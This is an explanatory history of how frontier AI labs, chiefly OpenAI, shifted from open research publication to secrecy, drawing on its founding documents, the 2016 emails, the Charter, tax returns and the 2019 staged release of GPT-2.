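# How frontier AI labs moved from open publication to secrecy

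## What a lab can publish, and what creeping norm change means

A frontier AI lab is a company or research group that builds some of the most capable artificial intelligence systems of its time. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are the best-known examples. In the mid-2010s, these labs published much of their research, roughly as university departments do, and OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to publish. In 2019 it released GPT-2, a program that writes text, in stages. In 2020 it offered the successor, GPT-3, only through a paid interface, and in 2023 it launched GPT-4 without disclosing the model's design or training method. Google tightened its publication rules over the same years, while Anthropic and Meta took different approaches.

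Describing this change requires a way to count what a lab makes public, and explaining it also requires distinguishing gradual drift from a deliberate decision.

### Eight disclosure items

A lab can be open about some parts of its work and secretive about others. The philosopher Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate matters, some easier to defend than others. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, likewise denied that openness and secrecy lie on a single axis. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), which discusses recent systems, calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy because the benefits and risks depend on which components a developer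 publishes together.

A language model such as GPT-4 is a neural network, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well. A lab can publish or withhold eight things about such a model.

| Item | What the lab makes public | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The fact that it has trained the model | Ask questions and prepare, but check nothing |
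| Test results | Scores on tests of ability and of safety | Compare models, largely on the lab's word |
| Architecture and size | The design of the network and the number of weights | Estimate running costs; start designing something similar |
| Training compute | The amount of calculation that training took | Estimate the cost and energy use, and who could afford to repeat it |
| Data | The training material, or a description of it | Look for bias, private material and leaked test questions |
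| Training method | The procedure and its settings | Try to reproduce the result, or apply the technique elsewhere |
| Code | The programs that train and run the model | Reproduce with less guesswork; find errors; adapt the programs, harmfully or otherwise |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced | Run the model, study it, modify it and remove its safeguards |

The items depend on one another. Even to check a test score, an outsider needs some access to the model, an account of how the lab ran the test and some knowledge of the training data. A high score is weak evidence of ability if the training data included the questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on their disclosures and found that they tested their main models extensively but often gave too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None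 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

Reproducing a model can take more than a published paper. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts what a developer can release into the model itself, components for analysing its risks, and components for replicating it. Solaiman points out that these categories overlap, and that nobody can replicate the same model without all of its original training data, even with every paper and program. Krakovna had already noted that a paper alone may not be enough to get the same result, because neural networks depend on settings that researchers tune by trial and error and on the computers they use.

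Running the model is simpler and takes either the weights or API access. With API access, outsiders send queries to a model on the developer's servers and never hold the weights. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) classes this as "semi-open". The developer can watch for misuse, limit the number of queries and cut a user off, but outsiders may still uncover some other details. Solaiman reports that a testing tool from EleutherAI, a research collective, let outsiders work out the sizes of GPT-3 models through OpenAI's interface.

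A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. The model is then called open weights, whether or not the data and method are published too. Anyone with suitable computers can run it, and the developer can neither track what people do with it nor stop them from disabling its filters. Publishing the weights is also hard to undo. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people try its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days. Still, weights are of little use to someone who cannot run the model, and large models exceed what ordinary personal computers can handle. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates availability from accessibility for this reason.

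Opinion about which item is most dangerous to share may have changed. In 2016 Krakovna thought papers and data were more essential to research than code, and safer to share because it was hard to reconstruct the code from them. She gave papers, data and source code as examples of technical information and did not mention weights. She was worried about a hypothetical future system with human-like general ability, which anyone with its code and enough computing power could start. When a model is very expensive to train, its weights are probably more sensitive than its code, because they spare the recipient that expense.

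These eight items are a coarse division of what a lab can publish. Wan and colleagues use 100 indicators, 12 of them on how a company acquires its data, and a lab may describe its data in a paragraph without letting anyone inspect it. Counting items therefore shows roughly how open a lab is, but can miss large reductions in the detail it gives within an item. A company may also stop disclosing something it disclosed before. In 2024, the AI developer AI21 Labs reported its training compute as 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, but in 2025 it gave no figure.

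### Publishing around 2015

Around 2015, AI research moved quickly and mostly in public. Researchers, including some at companies, posted preprints (papers put online before peer review), and many also shared code. Krakovna judged in 2016 that a policy of releasing no source code would be impractical, because AI researchers had strong incentives to share at least some of it, both to gain recognition and to let others replicate their work.

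Those incentives explain much of why companies let their employees publish. A researcher's standing rested on public work, so an employer that forbade publication was asking recruits to give up their reputation in the field. The company's own reputation grew with theirs. Companies also published to gain access to other people's ideas. Bostrom draws on the concept of "absorptive capacity" from the economics of innovation, which holds that a firm doing original research in the open becomes better able to follow the state of the art, including what it did not invent. None of these motives requires a belief in openness for its own sake, and all of them could weaken if a company pulled so far ahead that it had less to learn from its rivals, or had a product to sell and therefore more to lose by publishing.

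Scientists also had a moral reason to publish, and the standard account of it is older than the field. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists consider binding. Merton called one of them "communism", meaning common ownership. Discoveries come from past and present collaboration, so they belong to the community. The discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition, which depends on publishing. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished. Others admired his talent but disapproved of his silence, even though he had nothing to gain by it.

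According to Merton, publication also keeps scientists honest, because other experts can test their claims. He thought this check was weaker when experts deal mainly with lay people, who cannot tell sound claims from spurious ones. A lab is close to that situation when it announces test scores to its customers but gives other researchers no way to check them.

Merton wrote that common ownership of findings is incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he cited an 1897 American court decision under which an inventor may withhold an invention from the public altogether. Scientists did not always follow this norm either. Mallick, in *Counter Norms*, describes a counter-norm of secrecy, by which scientists protect their newest findings in order to publish first, patent them or apply them. The 2015 baseline, the practice that people then treated as normal, was therefore less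 than full disclosure. Company researchers published findings and often code, but a company could keep a dataset or a commercial system to itself without anybody thinking that it had broken a rule.

### Four tests for creeping norm change

A norm can change because people debate it and agree on a new one, or through small steps that each look modest beside the one before, until the practice is one that few would have accepted at the outset. Fisheries experts had a version of this problem when they judged a depleted stock against its size at the start of their own careers instead of its size before heavy fishing. Staff turnover at a lab could have a similar effect, since new employees learn what is normal from the lab's practice in the year they join.

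Creeping norm change, as a term for this process, applies where four conditions hold:

1. People judge each step against the last one, not against the practice at the start.
2. Each step has its own local reason, tied to a particular model or moment.
3. An exception becomes the default without anyone deciding that it should.
4. Nobody with the power to reverse course compares the end with the beginning.

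The closest concept in the research literature is the "normalization of deviance", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas escaped through rubber seals in a booster rocket, and all seven crew members died. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she expected to find managers who had knowingly broken safety rules, but found that the supposed violations followed NASA's procedures. Engineers had seen damage to the seals after earlier flights, analysed it and classed it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a standard, and after the shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting more damage. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that the formal review before each launch "ratified" this pattern when it might have reversed it, because the review relied on the engineers'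 own assessments.

Vaughan could reach that conclusion because a presidential commission had opened the archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. AI labs have opened nothing comparable, so it is important to state beforehand what evidence would count against each condition.

If people were still judging by the original standard, their writing from the time should show it. An announcement or staff memo that compared a new restriction with the lab's founding practice would be evidence against a moving baseline, and so would protest. Merton inferred the norms of science partly from people's indignation at breaches of them. By the same reasoning, a norm survives as long as people demand an excuse for departing from it. It would be a sign that the norm had lapsed if a lab withheld something without giving a reason and nobody asked for one.

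An early plan that set out the later steps would be evidence against the idea that each step had its own local reason. The steps would then be parts of one policy, however the lab explained them in public. Internal documents are better evidence on this point than announcements, because a lab may give the press a local reason while acting on a general one. Staff could even see drift in steps that the directors considered a strategy.

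Whether an exception gradually became the default is easier to determine, at least in principle. A dated decision would be evidence against it, such as a written rule that the lab will withhold training details from then on unless someone makes a case for release. So would a return to the old practice with the next model, since that would show the exception had not become the default.

The condition about people with power is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something never happened. A single set of board minutes could refute it by showing that the directors compared current practice with the original promise and chose to continue. Complaints from journalists, academics or junior staff could not refute it, however exact their comparison, because none of them could change the policy. Companies keep their deliberations private, so the absence of such minutes from the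 public record is weak evidence that no such meeting took place.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, which applies Vaughan's concept to the safety practices of AI companies. They concede that revised policies and the departure of safety researchers are as consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions as with drift. They suggest that the two can be partly told apart by what came before the change, since learning should follow new information about safety and drift should follow competitive events. The same test can be applied to disclosure by asking whether a lab stopped publishing an item after it saw evidence of misuse or after a rival caught up. The answer will often be unclear, because both may happen in the same year.

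The comparison with Challenger has an important limit. The shuttle engineers were relaxing a standard that existed to keep a crew alive, while a norm of publication protects other things, and keeping it can do harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where developers can manage the risks, but warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term but was much less sure about the long term, partly because it might intensify a race in which developers accept greater risks to win. But Solaiman names the concentration of power as one of the most prominent arguments for giving outsiders access. Krakovna thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both very bad.

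Publishing less may therefore have been the right policy, and a lab did not fail merely by leaving the norm of 2015. The four conditions concern how a practice changed. They can show whether anybody with authority weighed the new practice against the old one, but not whether the new one is worse. At least one person proposed doing that weighing in advance. Krakovna suggested in 2016 that the leading AI companies draw up joint guidelines on what they would share and what they would keep back.

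## How OpenAI's written commitments to openness changed

OpenAI committed to openness in several documents, which differed in wording and legal force. A press announcement is hard to enforce, but a state attorney general can hold an American charity to the purposes stated in its certificate of incorporation.

### The founding documents

On December 8, 2015, OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware. A copy is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the California authorities. The certificate's third article says the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing a program means publishing its code so that anyone may use and change it. The words "seek to" and "when applicable" left the directors a lot of discretion, and the article does not specify when open-sourcing would apply. The fifth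 article was firmer, dedicating the corporation's property "irrevocably" to the purposes in the third.

In its public announcement three days later, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. This went further than permitting researchers to publish, but did not require them to. Of the eight disclosure items, the commitment probably covered architecture, training method and code, since papers and programs usually contain these. OpenAI did not mention training data or weights.

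The announcement also described openness as broad access to the technology, which is separate from access to the research. OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with the investor Sam Altman and publicly argued for this idea. In an interview quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*, he said that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

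In private, the founders had already discussed limits. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would keep talking about which work to open-source and which to hold back. On November 20 he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and he wanted the researchers' employment contracts to refer to it. OpenAI (2024) later published the November email. The table of contents of the bylaws filed in California lists no article on releasing technology, so the founders may have dropped the idea or put the rule elsewhere.

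OpenAI also had to describe its mission every year to the US Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted these descriptions from the tax returns for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 return, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI "as part of a larger community" and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The California form of August 2017 has almost the same words.

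This sentence covers plans and capabilities but not methods, so a lab could keep to it by announcing what its models can do and what it intends to build next, without publishing any training procedures. OpenAI probably meant more than that, because a community of researchers can hardly build anything together without sharing research.

### The emails of January 2016

About three weeks after the announcement, someone wrote to Musk to object to the way he, Altman and their colleagues were praising open-source AI in interviews. The sender argued that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He pointed Musk to a blog essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, and asked for counter-arguments. OpenAI blacked out his name when it published the thread, but readers have often taken him to be Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders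 regarded as their main rival.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely conceded the point in a reply to Musk on a thread that included Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer. He restated the essay's worry that if very powerful AI arrived suddenly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, full openness would make it easy for an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. As OpenAI came closer to building AI, he wrote, it would "make sense to start being less open". He added that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup."

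In the full sentence, which VentureBeat quoted, Sutskever added the qualification in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI (2024) first made the exchange public on March 5, 2024, more than eight years after it took place, in response to a lawsuit by Musk. He had complained that OpenAI was now in effect a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported, but the emails showed that he had once agreed to less openness. The post, signed by Sutskever and four others, ends its quotation just before the remark about recruitment. It also describes the exchange narrowly, saying Musk understood that the mission did not imply "open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that can do most human work). Sutskever's email went further, because it accepted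 withholding the science even before AGI was built.

### The Charter and the 2018 tax return

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, after collecting comments on the text from people inside and outside the organisation. OpenAI wrote that its work on public goods "includes publishing most of our AI research" today. But it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its "traditional publishing" in the future, and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

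OpenAI's forecast that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less was vague. It didn't specify a date, a level of capability or who would decide. OpenAI was more specific elsewhere in the Charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Outsiders could at least argue about whether that condition had been met, whereas almost any reduction in publishing would fit the forecast as long as OpenAI cited safety or security.

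OpenAI gave no competitive reason for publishing less. Elsewhere in the Charter, it wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge to have influence, that it would need substantial resources, and that it feared a race that left no time for precautions, but it didn't connect these points with publication. By its own later account, OpenAI had realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, far more than it thought it could raise as a nonprofit. That gave it an obvious commercial motive for keeping its methods from rivals. The Charter doesn't define "security", which could perhaps include guarding trade secrets but more naturally means protection against harm. If OpenAI later withheld something for competitive reasons, it would therefore go beyond the reason it gave in 2018.

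The Charter is evidence against one condition for creeping norm change, that each step has its own local reason. OpenAI had published a general reason for publishing less before it restricted any of its best-known models. But it had not published a sequence of steps, so a careful reader of the Charter in 2018 could expect less openness without knowing what OpenAI would stop publishing or when.

OpenAI completed its 2018 tax return at least eight months after the Charter came out in April, because its accounting year ended on December 31. Willison compared the mission statements in the returns and found that the 2018 version dropped the whole sentence about a larger community and sharing openly. Fortune (2026) likewise printed that sentence outside the quotation marks for 2018 and 2019. OpenAI gave no reason for the deletion in the return. It may have been bringing the text into line with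 the Charter, or only shortening it. OpenAI kept the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" until the return for 2024, six years after the one that dropped the sentence about sharing openly.

The Charter gained legal weight. When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, even at the expense of their financial stakes. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs an affiliated company, gives the Charter's principles precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Neither arrangement did much to protect publication, because OpenAI had written in the Charter that it expected to publish less.

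### A concealed plan or an early view of risk

The January 2016 emails can be read as proof that OpenAI's leaders meant to close the lab from the start and advertised openness to attract staff, and the dates lend this reading some support. Nearly twenty months after the exchange, OpenAI was still telling California that it wanted to share its plans openly, and its form did not indicate that its leaders expected to become less open. Two of the three directors named on the form, Musk and Altman, had been on the email thread. Recruits had the most reason to care because their reputations depended on publishing, and Sutskever's bracketed remark suggests he knew openness would attract them. A researcher who joined in 2016 because of the announcement would have wanted to know that Sutskever, the research director, considered the policy temporary.

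But these emails lack the detail of a plan. Sutskever did not say what OpenAI would withhold, when, or who would decide. He was answering a critic, and Musk agreed in one word. OpenAI published a milder version of the main idea in its Charter twenty-seven months later, and only the recruitment motive stayed private until 2024. The founding documents had never promised complete openness.

The other reading is that Sutskever held a reasonable early view of risk. An outsider had warned OpenAI that openness could be dangerous, and Sutskever took the warning seriously. Careful people outside OpenAI, including Bostrom and Krakovna, had similar doubts about full openness at the time. Altman had also proposed a board veto before both the announcement and the critic's email, and OpenAI had no product to protect in January 2016, so the founders had not invented the concern to excuse a commercial decision.

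This reading explains why Sutskever expected to publish less later, but not why he wanted to publish everything until then. His stated reason for that was recruitment. The argument supports withholding research that would help someone build a dangerous system, but it does not obviously justify concealing the size of a commercial model or the broad contents of its training data.

The two readings are compatible, and the evidence best fits a mixture of them. Sutskever and Musk agreed privately that openness would not last, for a reason they probably believed, and nobody on the email thread is known to have told recruits. That was less than candid, but it was far from a schedule for withholding particular models. The emails matter to the idea that norms changed gradually mainly because they separate the leaders from the staff. Leaders who had agreed in 2016 that the lab should become less open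 did not need to drift into that position, but employees who knew only the public texts might have.

### When the open-source clause left the certificate

OpenAI later removed the open-source clause from its certificate, but published accounts give different dates. The best evidence is in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees opposed a corporate restructuring. The letter quotes the nonprofit's purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", from amended articles filed on April 23, 2020. It does not mention the open-source clause, but the new wording appears to have replaced the statement of purpose that contained the clause, so it is fairly safe to infer that the clause was removed that day.

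Another possible date, 2022, comes from coverage of the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. *Live updates*, by the local television station KTVU, summarised part of the closing argument of OpenAI's lawyer as "Altman said in 2022 OpenAI publicly amended its certification". The year could be that of the amendment or of Altman's remark about it. April 2020 is more probable, because a dated filing is stronger evidence than a reporter's hurried paraphrase. If so, OpenAI dropped the clause in the same year that it began to offer GPT-3 through a paid interface.

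People also disagree about why OpenAI chose not to be open source. According to the same KTVU summary, the point was to avoid accelerating competitors' progress. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI's side gave a reason in court that is not in the Charter. That reason may not be purely commercial, since a lab that fears a reckless race may want to slow its rivals for the sake of safety.

In its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to the Attorney General of California, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations granted that open-source AI gives cause for concern, but claimed that OpenAI had changed its purpose in order to maximise profits and benefit investors. The coalition argued that OpenAI could not lawfully spend money donated under the old purpose on the new one, or use what it had built with that money. OpenAI (2025) rejected the petition the following month.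 The coalition inferred the profit motive from OpenAI's wider conduct, and the summary of its case cites no document from the time of the change that states this motive. The 2026 verdict in Musk's lawsuit did not settle the matter, because the jury found that he had sued too late.

Under the bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017, the corporation's members had the right to vote on any amendment to its certificate of incorporation, and the members were the directors themselves. Unless the directors had changed that rule by 2020, they had to approve the text that replaced the clause about open-sourcing, either by a vote or by written consent. So on at least one occasion, the directors probably had the original wording in front of them and approved new wording. OpenAI has not published the board minutes that might show whether they discussed openness or treated the change as routine legal tidying.

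### From sharing research to sharing benefits

Sutskever's private definition of "open" gradually became the official one. The 2015 announcement included both published research and widely distributed AI. In the Charter, OpenAI put these under separate headings and expected to cut back only on publishing. The purpose quoted from the 2020 certificate concerns benefits. In its tax return for 2021, OpenAI replaced the goal to "help the world build safe AI technology" with developing and deploying that technology itself. This weakened the case for sharing research, since OpenAI would not need to tell others how to build AI if it built the AI for them. By the return for 2024, the stated goal was a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity.

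OpenAI defended its record in the same terms when it published the emails in March 2024. It pointed to a free version of its chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and to Albania's use of its tools in applying to join the European Union. It mentioned open-source contributions only in passing. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to put its tools "in the hands of everyone", but also to open-source "very capable models", so it had not abandoned the older meaning of openness.

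The newer meaning is defensible, because far more people can use a free chatbot than can read a paper on neural networks, and wide distribution was part of the founding promise. But the two kinds of openness give outsiders different powers. A lab can offer its model to the whole world while disclosing only one of the eight items, that the model exists. Its users depend on the company's prices and rules, while a researcher who already has the method or the weights can keep working if the company changes its policy.

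OpenAI's agreement with California shows how far its written commitments had moved by the autumn of 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the terms on which the state would not oppose the company's restructuring. The nonprofit may have access to the advanced research of the company it controls, but only under arrangements that preserve the value of the intellectual property. Ten years earlier, OpenAI had offered its patents to the world. Under the agreement, the company must now report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It must also publish the Charter as the principles by which it will carry out the mission, but this does not oblige it to publish research.

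Six months later OpenAI issued another statement, *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) listed democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He described democratisation as giving everyone access to AI and not leaving the key decisions about it to AI labs alone. He did not mention publishing research, or explain the omission. Under adaptability he promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Had OpenAI followed that rule earlier, it would have had to explain the sentence missing from the 2018 tax return and the clause missing from the certificate.

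Altman's new statement of five principles does not mention the Charter, so it is unclear whether the principles replace it, summarise it or stand beside it. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter. In June 2026 it was still on the company's website, and it still said that OpenAI publishes most of its AI research "today".

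## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI predicted in its Charter that it would publish less. Ten months later, on February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2 and kept most of it private. It then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model that November.

### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and approved. Given the opening of a news story or an essay, the model wrote a continuation. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), acknowledged that a good sample usually took a few tries. About half of the samples were reasonable on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning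 under water.

OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's test scores, architecture and size (1.5 billion parameters), and outlined its training data and method. It also released a working model about a twelfth of that size, with the code needed to generate text from it. It withheld the weights of the larger models, the dataset and the training code. Outsiders could therefore try a weaker version of GPT-2 but could not run the model that had produced the published scores.

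OpenAI thought the full model could make several kinds of deception cheaper, including misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). These were forecasts, and OpenAI wrote that it was not sure withholding the model was the right decision. It accepted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

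### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), describes the whole period as a staged release. In February, however, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and had not said that it would ever release the larger models. It introduced the idea of stages in a May update, and was then delaying the larger models rather than withholding them indefinitely.

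| Month in 2019 | Weights | What OpenAI released alongside | What it was waiting to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text | How people would use a small model, and how soon others would build a large one |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector | How well readers and programs could spot the text, and what biases it contained |
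| August | 774 million | The first follow-up report and a template for sharing models with researchers | What its research partners would find, and whether anyone would misuse this version |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report | Nothing further about GPT-2, though it wanted other developers to learn from the process |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later revised the counts.

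At each stage OpenAI relied heavily on comparing its model with what others already had or could soon build. In May it judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full model, and thought that many groups could already train something similar. In August it said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the 774-million version in the same announcement, though it wrote that new findings about how convincing the text was had made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November other developers had published larger language models, but OpenAI still released the full model to provide an example of a completed staged release.

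Four research organisations studied the larger versions before the public could download them. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and had to report on its work every four weeks. Partners also had to send any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could forbid publication only on safety grounds. The partners were therefore not fully independent, even if OpenAI never used that power. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not worry about losing access after an unflattering result.

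### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran surveys for the partnership with Cornell University. To imitate a propagandist who picks the best output by hand, they first had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs, 20 times at each of three model sizes, and kept the three or four most readable continuations. Readers found text from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time, and text from the two larger models about 75 percent of the time. In one group that OpenAI cited in August, 72 percent judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real ones.

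In October, Kreps and McCain tested how convincing GPT-2's stories would be if a spammer used them without picking the best ones. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model size from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each size, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the full model perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million version.

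Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that a machine might be the author. These results are striking given that one of the model's stories described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But the October survey covered only one topic and included no real article for comparison. Kreps and McCain also tested the model sizes one after another, so the groups of readers may have differed.

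OpenAI wrote that it was more inclined to release the full model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version released in August. This reasoning holds only if the August release was itself acceptable, because it compares the full model with one that anyone could already download. The gain in credibility over the 355-million-parameter version was more than four times as large. OpenAI was judging the release against the previous step, as people do when norms shift gradually, though here the steps were towards openness.

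### Extremist text, detection and observed misuse

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning they trained it further, on right-wing extremist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings, producing a separate model for each. They generated about 50 texts from each model by prompting it to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. The texts used the vocabulary of their sources and their arguments were mostly consistent, though the right-wing model's output briefly called for the destruction of Christianity before returning to its attack on Islam. The experiment was relevant to the decision about whether to release the weights, because anyone who has them can fine-tune a model without asking its developer.

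Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The Middlebury team used the detector built into Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The detector missed most of the fine-tuned output in a small sample, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine-generated text. The researchers concluded that if it flagged even one or two percent of a group's posts, investigators would have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

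OpenAI tested its detectors on samples that were half human and half synthetic, so guessing would score 50 percent. Its simple detector from May was 88 percent accurate when the synthetic text came from the smallest version of GPT-2, but 74 percent accurate when it came from the full model. These figures rose to 97 and 93 percent when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, which makes its writing more predictable. A better detector in November reached about 95 percent on the full model. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need 99.9 percent or more. A high threshold makes sense because a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing would make 50,000 false accusations in every million human-written posts.

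OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into people with few skills, people able to build a malicious tool, and well-resourced groups such as those backed by states. They found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no sign that anybody was carrying them out. The discussion had faded by mid-May. They could not observe the well-resourced groups in the same way, but knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

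When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. That was a reasonable ground for releasing it, but it doesn't show whether withholding the model had been necessary. Monitoring would have found much the same thing whether the delay had given people time to prepare or GPT-2 had never been much use to propagandists who could write the text themselves.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

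Many researchers objected first to the publicity. According to The Next Web, OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, and a wave of alarming headlines appeared on the same day. The researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen results from the large model but no researcher he knew of had. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found GPT-2's writing astoundingly humanlike but called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought.

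OpenAI's representatives replied that they had not meant to present GPT-2 as known to be dangerous, but were unsure whether it was and worried about text generators in general. But the monitoring gave the critics some support. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early talk of misuse on forums to the media attention, so the announcement had interested some of the people OpenAI hoped to keep away from the model.

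Others thought the threat was weak. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, made the argument at length in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies, because knowing about a bomb does not save anyone from it, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know what they can do. In his example, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage even though schoolchildren can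 use it.

Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to deceive. In OpenAI's best-known sample, about a herd of English-speaking unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. But readers in the Cornell surveys forgave errors of that kind. The surveys also suggest that the public was not yet as sceptical of synthetic text as it had become of photographs. Wider release might have taught people to be sceptical, as Zhang hoped, but his analogy does not show how long that would take or how much harm people would suffer in the meantime.

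Zhang's argument about science was stronger. Researchers could build on one another's work within days because they shared it, he argued, and they could check surprising claims only by running the code. He wrote that nobody doubted this result, because OpenAI had earned trust through its earlier open work, but that other labs might copy its secrecy without having earned that trust. He would accept a short delay for a risky deceptive technology if the lab committed to a release date. OpenAI never quite committed to one. In August it planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

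OpenAI's main defence was that AI researchers would eventually have to decide what was safe to publish, as biologists and computer security experts already did, and that it wanted to start with an experiment. This argument did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told critics that the point was partly to discuss the problem and find better methods. Practising on a doubtful case makes sense, because a lab that first withholds a model when the danger is already serious has no tested way of sharing it with outside researchers or asking rivals to wait. The drawback is that a lab can justify a practice case with a weaker reason than it would need for a real one, and people may remember the precedent better than the doubts about it.

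### What the replications implied

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own model of 1.5 billion weights and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In a note titled *Addendum*, he conceded that it was much worse than GPT-2. On one standard text-prediction test, where lower is better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model scored 109.47. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but did not know every detail of how GPT-2 was trained. He guessed that his model was no more dangerous than the smallest official version of GPT-2, but still kept it private because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would undermine his argument for caution.

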